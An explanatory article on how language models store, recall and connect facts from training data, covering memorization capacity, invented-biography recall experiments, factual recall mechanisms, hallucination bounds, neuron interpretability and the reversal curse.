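# How a language model connects information across its training data

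## What a model keeps of its training data

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given some words, it computes a probability for every possible next token, which can be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The surrounding software picks one token, appends it and runs the model again. The model's parameters, or weights, are a very long list of numbers that determine these probabilities. During training, the developer runs the model over an enormous collection of text, the training corpus, and adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. The finished model consists of the weights and does not include the corpus.

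Yet a model's answers often look as if they were written with the whole training corpus at hand. A model can name the capital of a small country, which many pages state. It can also compare two novels that no critic has compared, or name a prizewinner when the question only hints at the year. The information for these last two answers was in separate texts, which the model processed at different times and cannot look up again.

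It is hard to find out how a model combines information from different parts of its training data. The weights aren't labeled by source, so nobody can point to the numbers that came from a given book. You also can't tell from a correct answer whether the model combined two facts itself or repeated a sentence in which a person had already combined them.

### One training step

Most of the computation in training goes into pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token in the corpus. Pretraining repeats one operation hundreds of thousands of times. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes this process for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute that released the training data along with the weights. The larger model in the family has 32 billion parameters.

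A step begins with a batch of text. For the 32-billion-parameter model a batch holds 1,024 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or about 8.4 million tokens. At every position in every sequence the model computes a probability for each token that might come next, using only the tokens before it. The true next token is right there in the text, so the training program can score the prediction. If the model gave the true token a probability p, the error at that position is −log₂ p. A probability of one half costs 1 bit, and a probability of one in a thousand costs about 10. The program averages these errors over the batch and then works backwards through the computation to find, for each weight, how fast the average error would rise if that weight grew slightly. This rate is the weight's gradient. Every weight then moves a little in the opposite direction:

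new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate for this model peaks at 0.0006 and ends at about a tenth of that. Practical training programs refine the rule, for instance by taking earlier gradients into account. After each update, the program discards the batch and loads the next one.

A document leaves a trace in the model only by changing its weights, and thousands of documents contribute to each change. Documents in the Olmo corpus average about 1,500 tokens, so about 5,500 of them contribute to a single training step. Documents in different sequences can affect each other only through the weights. If they are in the same batch, the model processes them separately and their gradients add up. If they are in different batches, the model processes the later one with weights that the earlier one has already changed slightly.

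The one exception is that a token in one document can sometimes draw directly on the text of another. Documents vary in length, so developers usually pack several into one training sequence, and a masking setting determines whether a token can draw on earlier documents in that sequence. *KORMo* (2025), a technical report on an open Korean model, describes two settings: causal masking, which lets each token draw on everything earlier in the sequence, and intra-document masking, which confines it to its own document. The KORMo developers tried both, got slightly better average scores with intra-document masking (44.5 against 43.4 percent), and adopted it.

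Attention between documents during training can help with the narrower task of combining facts. In *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*, Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025) trained small open models further on Wikipedia articles, then asked questions that each required several articles, which the models had to recall and write out before answering. One of the models, Gemma 2 2B, answered 58.6 percent correctly when each article had its own sequence and 63.7 percent when two related articles shared one. When the articles shared a sequence but attention between them was switched off, the score was 61.2 percent. At twice the batch size, switching off this attention left almost no gain (60.3 against 60.1 percent). Prato and colleagues conclude that the benefit disappears without attention between documents, which slightly overstates their results, since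 about half of it remained at the smaller batch size. They also found that keeping the same articles together throughout training did worse than never packing them.

In that experiment, though, the articles in a sequence came from a list made for one question, and pretraining has no such lists. If developers shuffle a corpus of Olmo's size at random, two particular documents have roughly a one in several hundred million chance of landing in the same sequence, and on average they are around 220,000 steps apart. So for nearly every pair of documents, the model can connect the two only through its weights.

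### From question to next token

A forward pass is one run of the model, from the input tokens to the probabilities for the next token. Olmo 3 is a transformer, like nearly all current language models, and its 32-billion-parameter version has 64 layers. The model holds a list of 5,120 numbers at each position in the text, and each layer updates that list in two steps. The attention part computes which earlier positions are relevant to the current one and brings in information from them, so that a pronoun's position can take on information about the person it refers to. The feed-forward part then transforms the list at each position separately.

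Each layer of a language model can use only what the layers below it have produced. So if a model needs one fact to look up another, it has to retrieve the first early enough to leave layers for the second lookup.

The context window is the text that a model can draw on while it produces an answer, including the question and whatever the model has already written. For Olmo 3 it was 8,192 tokens during pretraining and about 65,000 after a later extension. Each new token becomes input to the next forward pass, so a model can write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers and use each written step in the steps that follow. Ettinger and colleagues trained one version of their model, Olmo 3 Think, to do this.

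Training continues after pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues trained their model on another 100 billion tokens of selected material, less than 2 percent of the pretraining amount, and then finetuned it. Finetuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as model answers to requests. Some later stages score whole answers instead of single tokens, but all of them change the weights.

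### How much can fit

Pretraining for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model used 5.5 trillion tokens, about 172 per parameter, over some 656,000 steps. Those tokens came from a corpus of 3.87 billion different documents. Wikipedia and Wikibooks make up 0.04 percent of the corpus.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much a model's weights can store by training models on random strings of tokens. Random strings contain no pattern to learn, so any success at predicting them must come from storage. The amount stored rose with the size of the dataset and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models. Doubling the numerical precision used in training raised this limit only slightly, from 3.5 to 3.8 bits.

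At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 32 billion parameters of Olmo 3 could hold about 14 gigabytes. The web pages in its training corpus take up about 4.5 bytes per token, so the full 5.5 trillion tokens come to roughly 25 terabytes of text. That is about 1,700 times the model's capacity, or 48 tokens for every bit. The comparison is rough, because Morris and colleagues tested no model above 1.5 billion parameters and ordinary text compresses well. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) places published estimates between 2 and 4 bits per parameter. Even with these corrections, the text would far exceed the model's capacity. The same paper cites a calculation that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorize every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, even after a hundred passes over the data.

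Olmo 3 is small by the standards of late 2026. Beam, an open-weight model from the company Reflection, has 501.3 billion parameters and learned from 23.8 trillion pretraining tokens, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). That leaves about 47 tokens per parameter, and so more room for each token, but Beam too would have to compress its corpus drastically. (Its design also activates only 23.4 billion of the parameters at a time, and Morris and colleagues did not measure models of that kind.)

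The arithmetic rules out a model that stores the whole corpus, but an average is a poor guide to any single passage. Models do memorize some passages, storing them well enough to reproduce them word for word or nearly so, and repetition in the corpus makes this more likely.

Morris and colleagues also studied what happens when a dataset exceeds a model's capacity. They first had to separate memorization from generalization, since a model that correctly answers "What is 2 to the power 100?" may have stored the line from its corpus or may be able to multiply. They therefore compared the trained model with a much more broadly trained reference model, and counted as memorized only the extra bits the trained model saved when compressing the text. On real text, models stored particulars until the dataset outgrew their capacity, then stored less about individual examples and began to learn reusable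 patterns. This is the best reason to expect models to connect documents at all, because a model without room for each text separately lowers its error by encoding what many texts share. But the result describes averages and doesn't show which connections a model will make.

### Three places where a connection can arise

*Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026), a short primer by the head of the research group Truthful AI, includes a good test question: who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born? Swift was born in 1989, and the Spanish novelist Camilo José Cela won the prize that year. Many texts give one of these facts, but the question mentions neither the year nor the novelist.

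Some page in the corpus, such as a list of trivia about the singer, may already state the connection. In that case a person made it, and the model only has to recall it, which means producing a fact from its weights when nothing in the context window states it. Evans thinks this is unlikely for the Swift question but concedes that researchers often can't be sure. For a famous pair of facts, there may be no practical way to rule it out, which is a good reason for experimenters to invent people and places that no existing text describes.

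A connection can also form in the weights during training, before anyone asks about it. Training on thousands of documents adjusts the same weights, and the simplest way to predict all the documents may be to encode something that none of them states. For example, a model can work out the identity of an unnamed city from distances scattered across the documents. Evans describes this as reasoning that takes place, in some sense, over the course of training, as the model learns to compress the data.

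The model can also make the connection while answering. In this case, the weights hold the facts about Swift and Cela separately, and the model combines them in response to the question. If it writes that Swift was born in 1989 and then names that year's laureate, it has combined the facts in its chain of thought, where anyone can read the steps. If it is told to answer at once and still writes "Camilo José Cela", it presumably combined them inside a forward pass, with 1989 as an unwritten intermediate result. There is some dispute about how reliably models can do this with facts they learned separately.

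Evans uses the term out-of-context reasoning for cases where a model reaches a conclusion that takes non-trivial reasoning, but the reasoning does not appear in the context window. The premises are not in the context window either, because the model learned them in training. The conclusion can form in the weights during training or inside a forward pass. The term excludes plain recall of something a document stated. It also excludes reasoning with written-out steps, which counts as in-context even when every fact in it comes from the weights.

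The 2023 paper by Berglund and colleagues that introduced the term used it more loosely than Evans does, at least as *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) summarises it, to mean the ability to recall specific facts from training when the context does not contain them. Naming the capital of France would qualify under that definition. Evans's narrower definition is more useful for asking how models connect information, but it is harder to apply, because one has to show that the answer required reasoning by ruling out a training document that already contained it.

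### Weights and search tools

Most people use language models through products, which can do things a model alone cannot. Many chat services search the web or the user's files and copy the passages they find into the context window, so the model can answer from that text. Prato and colleagues use the established terms "open-book question answering" for when the model is given documents and "closed-book question answering" for when it has only its weights.

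A model's weights contain only what it learned from its training data. Searching doesn't change them, so a product can look up this morning's news without the model learning from it. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, defines the knowledge cutoff as the date on which data collection stopped. One model may have several such dates. Olmo 3, for example, was trained on web pages collected up to the end of 2024 and a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023.

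The links that a search product attaches to an answer are easy to misread for the same reason. They lead to pages that the software fetched while answering, and don't show which training documents shaped the rest of the answer. A product might also find Taylor Swift's birth year on the web and supply the novelist's name from the weights in the same reply. That answer is not out-of-context reasoning, because one of the premises is in the context window.

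## Invented biographies: when a stored fact can be recalled

A model can fail to answer a question about a fact stated in one training document, even if it can complete the document's sentence perfectly. It has nothing to combine, but the question rarely has the same wording as the document. For example, a biography may contain the words "Abraham Lincoln was born in Hodgenville", and a user may ask which town Lincoln came from.

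Real facts are poorly suited to studying recall, because the training data may contain the test question and its answer, perhaps paraphrased or translated. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) avoided this problem by inventing 100,000 people and training small models from scratch on their biographies.

### People who never existed

A program picked each person's name, birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer independently and at random, so no fact about a person helped to guess another, except that the city of work followed from the employer's headquarters. The program then turned the six facts into six sentences, always in the same order, choosing the wording of each from about 50 templates. The biography of Anya Briar Forger, for example, gives her birth date (2 October 1996), birth city (Princeton), university (MIT), field (communications), employer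 (Meta Platforms) and city of work (Menlo Park), in that order. Her name appears only in the first sentence.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained a transformer with 124 million parameters on these texts alone, going through them 540 times. They then finetuned it on six questions and answers about each person in half of the group, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on the same six questions about the other half. Only an exact match counted as correct. The model had learned the form of the questions and had trained on the biography of everyone in the test, but it had never trained on a question about any of them.

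After pretraining, the model could recite the biographies, predicting the first token of each fact from the preceding text with more than 99 percent accuracy. When finetuned on questions about half of the people, it learned nearly all of those answers. It answered only 9.7 percent of the questions about the other half correctly, with 33 percent accuracy on birth dates and very low accuracy on most other facts.

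Lack of capacity can't explain the failure. The five independent facts take about 47 bits per person, or under 5 million bits for everyone. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, the model could hold nearly a hundred times as much. A model with 682 million parameters failed in the same way after 1,350 passes. Allen-Zhu and Li also tested whether finetuning had overwritten what the model learned in pretraining, by freezing the pretrained weights and training only a small addition to them. Accuracy barely improved.

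Writing each biography in more than one way did help. Allen-Zhu and Li repeated the experiment on new versions of the collection that kept the same facts but varied the wording or the order of the sentences.

| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Correct answers about people outside the finetuning set |
|---|---|
| One text, same sentence order for everyone | 9.7% |
| One text, random sentence order | 4.4% |
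| Five texts with different wording, same order | 41% |
| Five texts with the same wording, different orders | 70% |
| Five texts with different wording and different orders | 96.6% |

The gains come from variety in the texts about the same person. The second row shows that shuffling isn't useful in itself. Giving each person a single text in a random order makes the collection more varied, but no individual's facts appear in a second arrangement. Adding a French translation raised accuracy to about 40 percent, and repeating the full name in place of "she" or "he" also helped.

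### What the model links to the name

When the model predicted Anya's employer during pretraining, it could use all the text before it, including her name, birth date, home town, university and field. The program chose from 67,200 birth dates and 200 towns, which make over 13 million combinations, so among 100,000 people the date and town alone almost always identify one person. Weights that link Meta Platforms to Anya's birth date and town therefore predict the text as well as weights that link it to her name, and nothing in the training favors the name.

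A question identifies the person only by name. If the weights produce the employer in response to a birth date and a town, the model can finish the biography and still be unable to get from "Anya Briar Forger" to "Meta Platforms". The model recalled birth dates better than the other facts because they always came first, when it had little but the name to predict them from. When the same person appears in several texts with the sentences in different orders, any fact may come first. The name is then the only clue that always precedes each fact, so linking each fact to the name becomes the most reliable way to predict all the texts.

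Allen-Zhu and Li tested this account with probes. A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a particular piece of information from a model's internal numbers. They froze the pretrained model, ran it over the biographies and took its last layer's list of numbers at six positions, one just before each fact. From each list, a linear classifier tried to name all six facts. (The probe could also adjust the model's input stage slightly, so they call it "nearly" linear.)

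In the model trained on one biography per person, the probe predicted the employer with about 2 percent accuracy, close to guessing, until the text was about to state it, when accuracy jumped to nearly 100 percent. In the model trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the probe predicted all six facts almost perfectly from the first position, before the text had stated any of them. Across training collections, the accuracy of a second kind of probe, which used only the person's full name as input, closely followed the accuracy on questions. This agreement makes it likely that whether the model can answer depends on the link between name and fact, although a successful probe doesn't prove that a model uses the information.

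Models also easily link one fact to another. In another version of the collection, Allen-Zhu and Li kept the sentences in pairs, with the birth date always before the birth city and the employer always before the city of work, and shuffled only the pairs. Probes predicted the second fact of a pair much better once the text had given the first. The city of work was generally the hardest fact for the models to recall, probably because the employer's name determines it completely, so a model can predict Menlo Park from "Meta Platforms" without linking it to the person.

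A different type of model, which fills in masked words using the text on both sides, showed the same tendency. It recalled birth dates and fields of study fairly well but struggled with cities, apparently because "WA" is such a good clue to "Bellevue" that the model learned to link the city to the state instead of to the person.

### Help from other people's biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li found two other ways to make facts recallable, which matter because few real people have five biographies with shuffled sentences. One was to mix the questions into pretraining. A model pretrained on all the biographies and on questions about half the people answered 86.6 percent of the questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person. It first learned the answers to the training questions, then used them to learn the matching biographies, and only much later became able to answer questions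 about everyone else. Questions made up 80 percent of the entries in that mixture, far more than in an ordinary corpus.

The other way is closer to how a web corpus looks. Allen-Zhu and Li added a second group of 100,000 "celebrities", each with five varied biographies, and left the original group with one text each. They finetuned the model only on questions about celebrities, then tested it on the original group. Accuracy was 4.4 percent without the celebrities and 86.8 percent with them, although the texts about the original group were the same. In a more realistic version, where a language model wrote the biographies freely, accuracy rose from 10.0 to 76.3 percent. The probes showed that adding celebrities also moved the facts about the original group to their names.

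So a model can learn how to store facts about people from those who are covered often, and then do the same for people described on only one page. Not all varied text has this effect. When Allen-Zhu and Li replaced the celebrity biographies with general encyclopedia and book text, the model's English improved but its recall did not. They recommend rewriting rare but important documents in several forms before pretraining, since finetuning often comes too late.

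In these experiments, models had to recall a fact about a named person. Recalling a name from a birth date is harder. Researchers have since used similar biographies to study questions that require recalling one fact to find another.

### From a name to an answer

Work on larger models with ordinary pretraining explains why the link to the name matters so much. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traces how GPT-2 XL and GPT-J complete sentences that state a fact, such as "Miles Davis plays the", which should continue with "trumpet". The models retrieve the fact in three steps.

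First, the early layers collect information about the musician at the last token of the name. Attention brings "Miles" to the position of "Davis", and the feed-forward parts of the next layers add attributes to the list of numbers there, such as jazz, trumpet and American. The computation at this position can't depend on "plays the", which comes later in the text, so the model has to retrieve many attributes without any information about which one the sentence needs. Geva and colleagues observed this by translating the list at that position into the vocabulary words it most favored. Many of those words were related to the subject, but far fewer were when the researchers canceled the updates from the early feed-forward parts.

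Second, information from "plays the" moves to the last position, where the model will produce its next token. Third, in later layers, attention at that last position draws on the position of "Davis" and extracts the fitting attribute, in this case the instrument. To find these routes, Geva and colleagues blocked attention between chosen positions in a few layers at a time and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. Blocking the words that express the relation consistently lowered that probability in earlier layers than blocking the name did.

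This mechanism works only if the model can retrieve the fact from the name alone. In a question about Anya, the early layers add her attributes based only on "Anya Briar Forger", so weights that respond to a birth date and a town add nothing.

Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact Finding*, looked more closely at the lookup itself by studying how Pythia 2.8B, an open model, recalls which sports well-known athletes play. The first layers combined the tokens of the athlete's name, and a few later feed-forward layers supplied the sport. A simple linear classifier could then read the sport off the last token of the name. The researchers could not break the lookup down further into steps that a person could follow. It seemed to involve many neurons at once, each of which also responded to other things.

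Training runs on invented biographies also show how a model acquires this machinery. A small transformer first learns general statistics, such as which universities occur and how often. Its error then stays level for a long time, at about what you would expect from a model that knew those statistics but nothing about individuals. During this plateau, the attention layers develop the route from the name to the position where the model must answer. The plateau is longer when the collection contains more people and shorter when some people appear much more often than others. The model learns facts about particular people only after the plateau, and at the same time it begins to assign facts confidently to people who were not in its training data.

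### How often two names must meet

Nobody controls how often a fact appears in a real corpus, or in how many wordings, but researchers can count these when the corpus is open. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, related such counts to a simple form of recall. They studied 25 factual relations, such as a country's capital or a musician's instrument, in two OLMo models and GPT-J.

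Their measure is an approximation. Between the middle of the network, where the model has processed "Miles Davis", and the last layer, where "trumpet" is about to come out, lie many layers of complicated computation. For some relations a single linear formula can replace all of it:

o ≈ W s + b

The list of numbers for the subject in a middle layer is s, and o is the list in the last layer that yields the answer. The matrix W and vector b are the same for every musician. Merullo and colleagues estimated W and b from eight examples per relation by measuring how small changes in s change o. They then used the formula to edit s for Miles Davis and checked whether the model answered "guitar". The share of edits that succeed is the relation's causality score, and they counted relations scoring above 0.9 as nearly perfectly linear.

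Earlier work had found that this formula fits over 80 percent of cases for a country's largest city, but under 30 percent for a star's constellation. Frequency accounts for much of the difference. Merullo and colleagues searched the roughly 2 trillion tokens of OLMo's corpus for some 10,000 names and terms, and counted how often a fact's subject and object occurred in the same training sequence. This count, averaged over each relation, had a correlation of 0.82 with the causality score, compared with 0.66 for counts of subjects alone and 0.59 for objects alone.

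Relations reliably reached the 0.9 score when their subjects and objects co-occurred in the training data an average of about 1,000 times for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, 2,000 for the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, and 4,000 for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model. It didn't matter when in training a relation passed the threshold. Some had passed it by the first checkpoint Merullo and colleagues examined, after 41 billion tokens, and already had a good linear form. The smaller OLMo model's higher threshold suggests that larger models may need fewer examples, but three models are too few to establish this.

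The threshold is an average over a whole relation, so it doesn't mean that a model needs 1,000 mentions to recall one particular fact. Some relations also had a linear form below the threshold. The counts were observed, not varied in an experiment, so part of the effect may come from something that accompanies frequency, plausibly variety of wording. In Allen-Zhu and Li's basic run, Anya's name and employer occurred together 540 times, always in the same text, and the model couldn't connect them. Two names that appear together 1,000 times in a web corpus usually do so in many different sentences.

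Merullo and colleagues could also work backwards from the quality of the linear formula to estimate roughly how often a term occurred in a model's pretraining data, and the estimates held up for a model trained on a different corpus. This gives outsiders some evidence about training data that a developer has not released.

### Facts that appear once

Many facts occur far less often than 1,000 times. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the share of facts that occur exactly once sets a lower limit on a model's errors, whatever its size or design. Their argument applies to arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which a model can't work out from anything else.

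Suppose a corpus contains ten statements of people's birthdays: four about Ada, three about Ben, and one each about Cleo, Dan and Eve. Suppose we remove one statement at random, train a model on the other nine, and ask it for the birthday we removed. If the statement was about Ada or Ben, the other nine still contain the answer. If it was about Cleo, Dan or Eve, the model can only guess, and a guess at a birthday is wrong 364 times out of 365. The model has to guess 3 times in 10, because three of the ten statements are the only one about their subject. The share of such statements in a corpus therefore estimates how often a new question from the same source will be about someone who isn't in the training data.

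For a large corpus, Kalai and colleagues prove that with a probability of at least 99 percent

error rate ≥ q − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

In this formula, N is the number of training examples, q is the share of them whose question is answered exactly once in the training data, and m is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's confidence departs from the frequencies in its training data. Suppose a corpus states birthdays a billion times, and 200 million people have their birthday stated only once. Then q is 0.20. Each person has 364 possible wrong birthdays, so 2/m is about 0.0055, and the term with N is about 0.0050. A model with δ = 0 must therefore get at least 18.9 percent of birthdays wrong.

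The result holds even for a model that perfectly recalls its corpus. The errors are about people the corpus leaves out, and the facts that occur once are used only to estimate how many such people there are. A real model will do worse, because it also fails to recall some facts that its corpus states, as Allen-Zhu and Li's models did.

A model can avoid these errors by declining to answer. If it always responded "I don't know", it would make no false statements, but its output would be very unlike its training text, in which people state birthdays, so δ would be large. Pretraining reduces δ, so the limit applies mainly to models fresh from pretraining. Kalai and colleagues argue that later training could teach models to abstain, but often doesn't because on most benchmarks a guess has a higher expected score than "I don't know". The limit is also weaker for facts that are less arbitrary than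 birthdays. For instance, a person's name is often a clue to their native language.

### Reading facts from single neurons

If models store facts in their feed-forward layers, researchers should in principle be able to read the facts there. A feed-forward layer consists of neurons. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, from the list of numbers at a position, and adds a fixed pattern to that list in proportion to the activation. A researcher who knew what each neuron does might be able to identify the stored facts without asking the model any questions.

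For years most researchers doubted that this would work, because many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The standard explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. Researchers therefore trained additional models, such as sparse autoencoders, to re-express the activations as a larger set of cleaner features. In early 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, meaning that a similarly small number of neurons accounts for a given piece of behavior.

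The open dispute began in October 2026, when *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that the field had misread its own evidence. Its author, Cammarata, works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped to establish the older view. The paper counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of the poles in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7 percent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. Cammarata attributes most of the apparent confusion to neurons that gradually extend their range during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

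Cammarata warns that the 90 percent depends on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as one thing. It also can't be compared directly with the 1.7 percent of neurons that Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI could interpret, because that project studied a different model with weaker tools. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a fairer comparison, in which Cammarata re-examined 500 random neurons of that older model, GPT-2 XL, and found one main meaning in about 70 percent.

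In November, Goodfire published more systematic measurements. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in a newer Qwen model raised its prediction error by only 2.9 percent. They also had AI agents write descriptions of individual neurons, which another model used to predict with 95 percent accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage. That task was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

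None of this work studies facts directly, though Shone and Dunlap (2026) come closest in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic. They looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it, and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of sampled cases or fewer. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, as Nanda and colleagues had suggested. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, and Shone and Dunlap conclude that facts are spread across many neurons but can still be interpreted.

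One of their examples shows how little this resembles a list of facts. A single neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the token "John" both when a prompt concerns the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. Neither fact is stored in that neuron. Each depends on a combination of neurons, and the same neuron can belong to many combinations.

Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, has raised two objections to Cammarata's essay. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he thinks it defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and that several of its examples still look like mixtures. According to the Hindustan Times article, he also objects that even if researchers can explain part of what a neuron does, they will find it hard to guarantee that they have found everything, because it may do something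 else in combination with other neurons. The second objection matters more for facts, which seem to exist only in combinations. Changing the definition would change the percentage of neurons that count as having a single meaning, but it wouldn't give anyone a way to check that a model has no further information about a person.

In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text, which usually worked less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They also examined models after "unlearning", which is finetuning meant to make a model forget dangerous material. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge but leave it in the weights, so a model's failure to answer a question is weak evidence that it has lost the fact.

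## Tom Cruise's mother: facts learned in one direction or one language

In 2023, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) named this failure, in which a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer questions that go from B to A.

Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities. It answered correctly 79 percent of the time, which gave them 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they gave it the parent's name and asked for a child, it succeeded for only 33 percent of the pairs, even though they asked ten times and counted one right answer as a success. OpenAI might have trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about private people, so they repeated the test on Llama-1 base models, which had no such training. These models were also much better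 at naming the parent than the child.

The celebrity test can't show what causes the gap, because outsiders don't know how often GPT-4's training corpus mentions a parent before the child. Pages about Tom Cruise may mention his mother, but few pages are about her. Berglund and colleagues needed facts that no corpus contained so that they could control the order.

### Daphne Barrington and Uriah Hawthorne

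The researchers had GPT-4 invent celebrities and descriptions, paired them at random, and finetuned GPT-3 on sentences stating the pairs. For 30 celebrities the name always came first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'"). For another 30 the description came first ("The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne"). Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, all in the same order, so a lack of paraphrases can't explain the result. The model also trained on another 30 celebrities whose facts appeared in both orders, so it had a chance to learn that such facts can be stated either way around.

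| Order in finetuning | Correct answers, same order | Correct answers, reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50 percent is low partly because the model had to reproduce a whole description exactly. In the tests with zero accuracy, when the prompt contained the description, the model gave the right name no higher a probability than a random name from the set. This held for four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Training a small GPT-3 on more than ten times as many documents did not help.

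The same models could reverse a statement if it was in the context window. When the prompt included "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" and three worked examples of the task, nearly every version of GPT-3 scored 100 percent in both directions. Attention can retrieve the name next to the film title from the prompt, but there is no sentence to retrieve it from when the fact is stored only in the weights.

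### Anya's biography from the other end

Allen-Zhu and Li found the same effect independently and published it within days, in Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models*. Their models learned the invented biographies from scratch, so the effect isn't specific to finetuning. Every biography began with the person's name. Allen-Zhu and Li asked the models for the first name of the person who was born on 2 October 1996 in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta Platforms in Menlo Park. Even with all six facts in the question, accuracy was close to zero. Varying and shuffling the biographies had made forward recall almost perfect, but it didn't help here, and neither did mixing such questions into pretraining. Accuracy improved only when the biographies gave some of the facts before the name.

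Allen-Zhu and Li also tested GPT-4 on *Pride and Prejudice*. Given a sentence from the novel, it produced the next one 65.9 percent of the time and the preceding one 0.8 percent of the time. It did better with the Bible, where it could write down the number of a verse, subtract one and recall the verse with that number. This works because Bible texts online have numbers both before and after each verse. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest adding line numbers to other important documents so that models can use the same method on them.

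Order matters even within a single fact. A model that could give Anya's full birth date could fail to give the year alone, because the year always followed the month and day in the biographies. When the biographies always gave the employer before the city of work, models could answer "which company and where" but did much worse on "where and which company".

Models also struggle to perform simple operations on facts they have stored. Allen-Zhu and Li took a model that could recall people's birth months almost perfectly and finetuned it to say whether a person was born in an even month. After training on 10,000 people, it answered correctly for 75.9 percent of the others, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A model trained to write the month down first reached 94.2 percent. When models had to compare two people's fields of study using an arbitrary ranking of 100 fields, accuracy was 53.9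 percent without writing the fields down and 99.6 percent with it. In both tasks, the model could use the facts far better once they were in the context window.

### Why the link runs one way

Berglund and colleagues sketch an explanation for this pattern based on next-token training. In the sentence about Daphne Barrington, her name comes before the film title, so the model has to predict the title from the name. Training therefore changes the weights so that her name brings up the film, which is the lookup that Geva and colleagues traced in the early layers. Weights that bring up her name in response to the title would help only where the title comes first, so the gradient from this sentence doesn't build that link. Berglund and colleagues call the update "myopic".

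Grosse and colleagues (2023) found independent evidence using influence functions, which estimate how much a training document affected an output. Berglund and colleagues report that, in this work, documents with two items in the same order as the question had far more influence than documents with the order reversed. The reversed documents seemed to help only by making the words of the answer more likely in general. Grosse and colleagues studied pretrained models of up to 52 billion parameters and found the same pattern in translation from English to Mandarin.

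Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested the explanation more directly by training models to fill in hidden words, so that a name at the start of a sentence could also become something to predict. On the fictitious celebrities, BERT, an older model of this type, answered 86.4 percent of reversed questions correctly, while models given ordinary next-token training scored near zero. Gemma 3 4B, a left-to-right model, reached 45.0 percent when a copy of each sentence with hidden words came before the full sentence. When the researchers hid other words but never the names, accuracy fell to 0 percent on all three datasets where they could make this comparison. Text on both sides of the name is therefore not enough, and the training has to require the model to predict the name at some point.

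In a controlled study, *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributed the failure to word order, rather than to models not understanding that "wife of" is the reverse of "husband of". When models trained on facts in both orders, they were almost equally accurate in both directions. The test questions need care because some true sentences can't be reversed. For example, "A cellist is a musician" doesn't imply that a musician is a cellist.

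### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to add the missing order to the training text. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once normally and once with the words in reverse order but names and other chosen phrases intact. These models did far better on reversal tasks than models given standard training with the same total computation. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) also changed only the training data, and raised a 1-billion-parameter model's score on reversed questions from near zero to about 50 percent.

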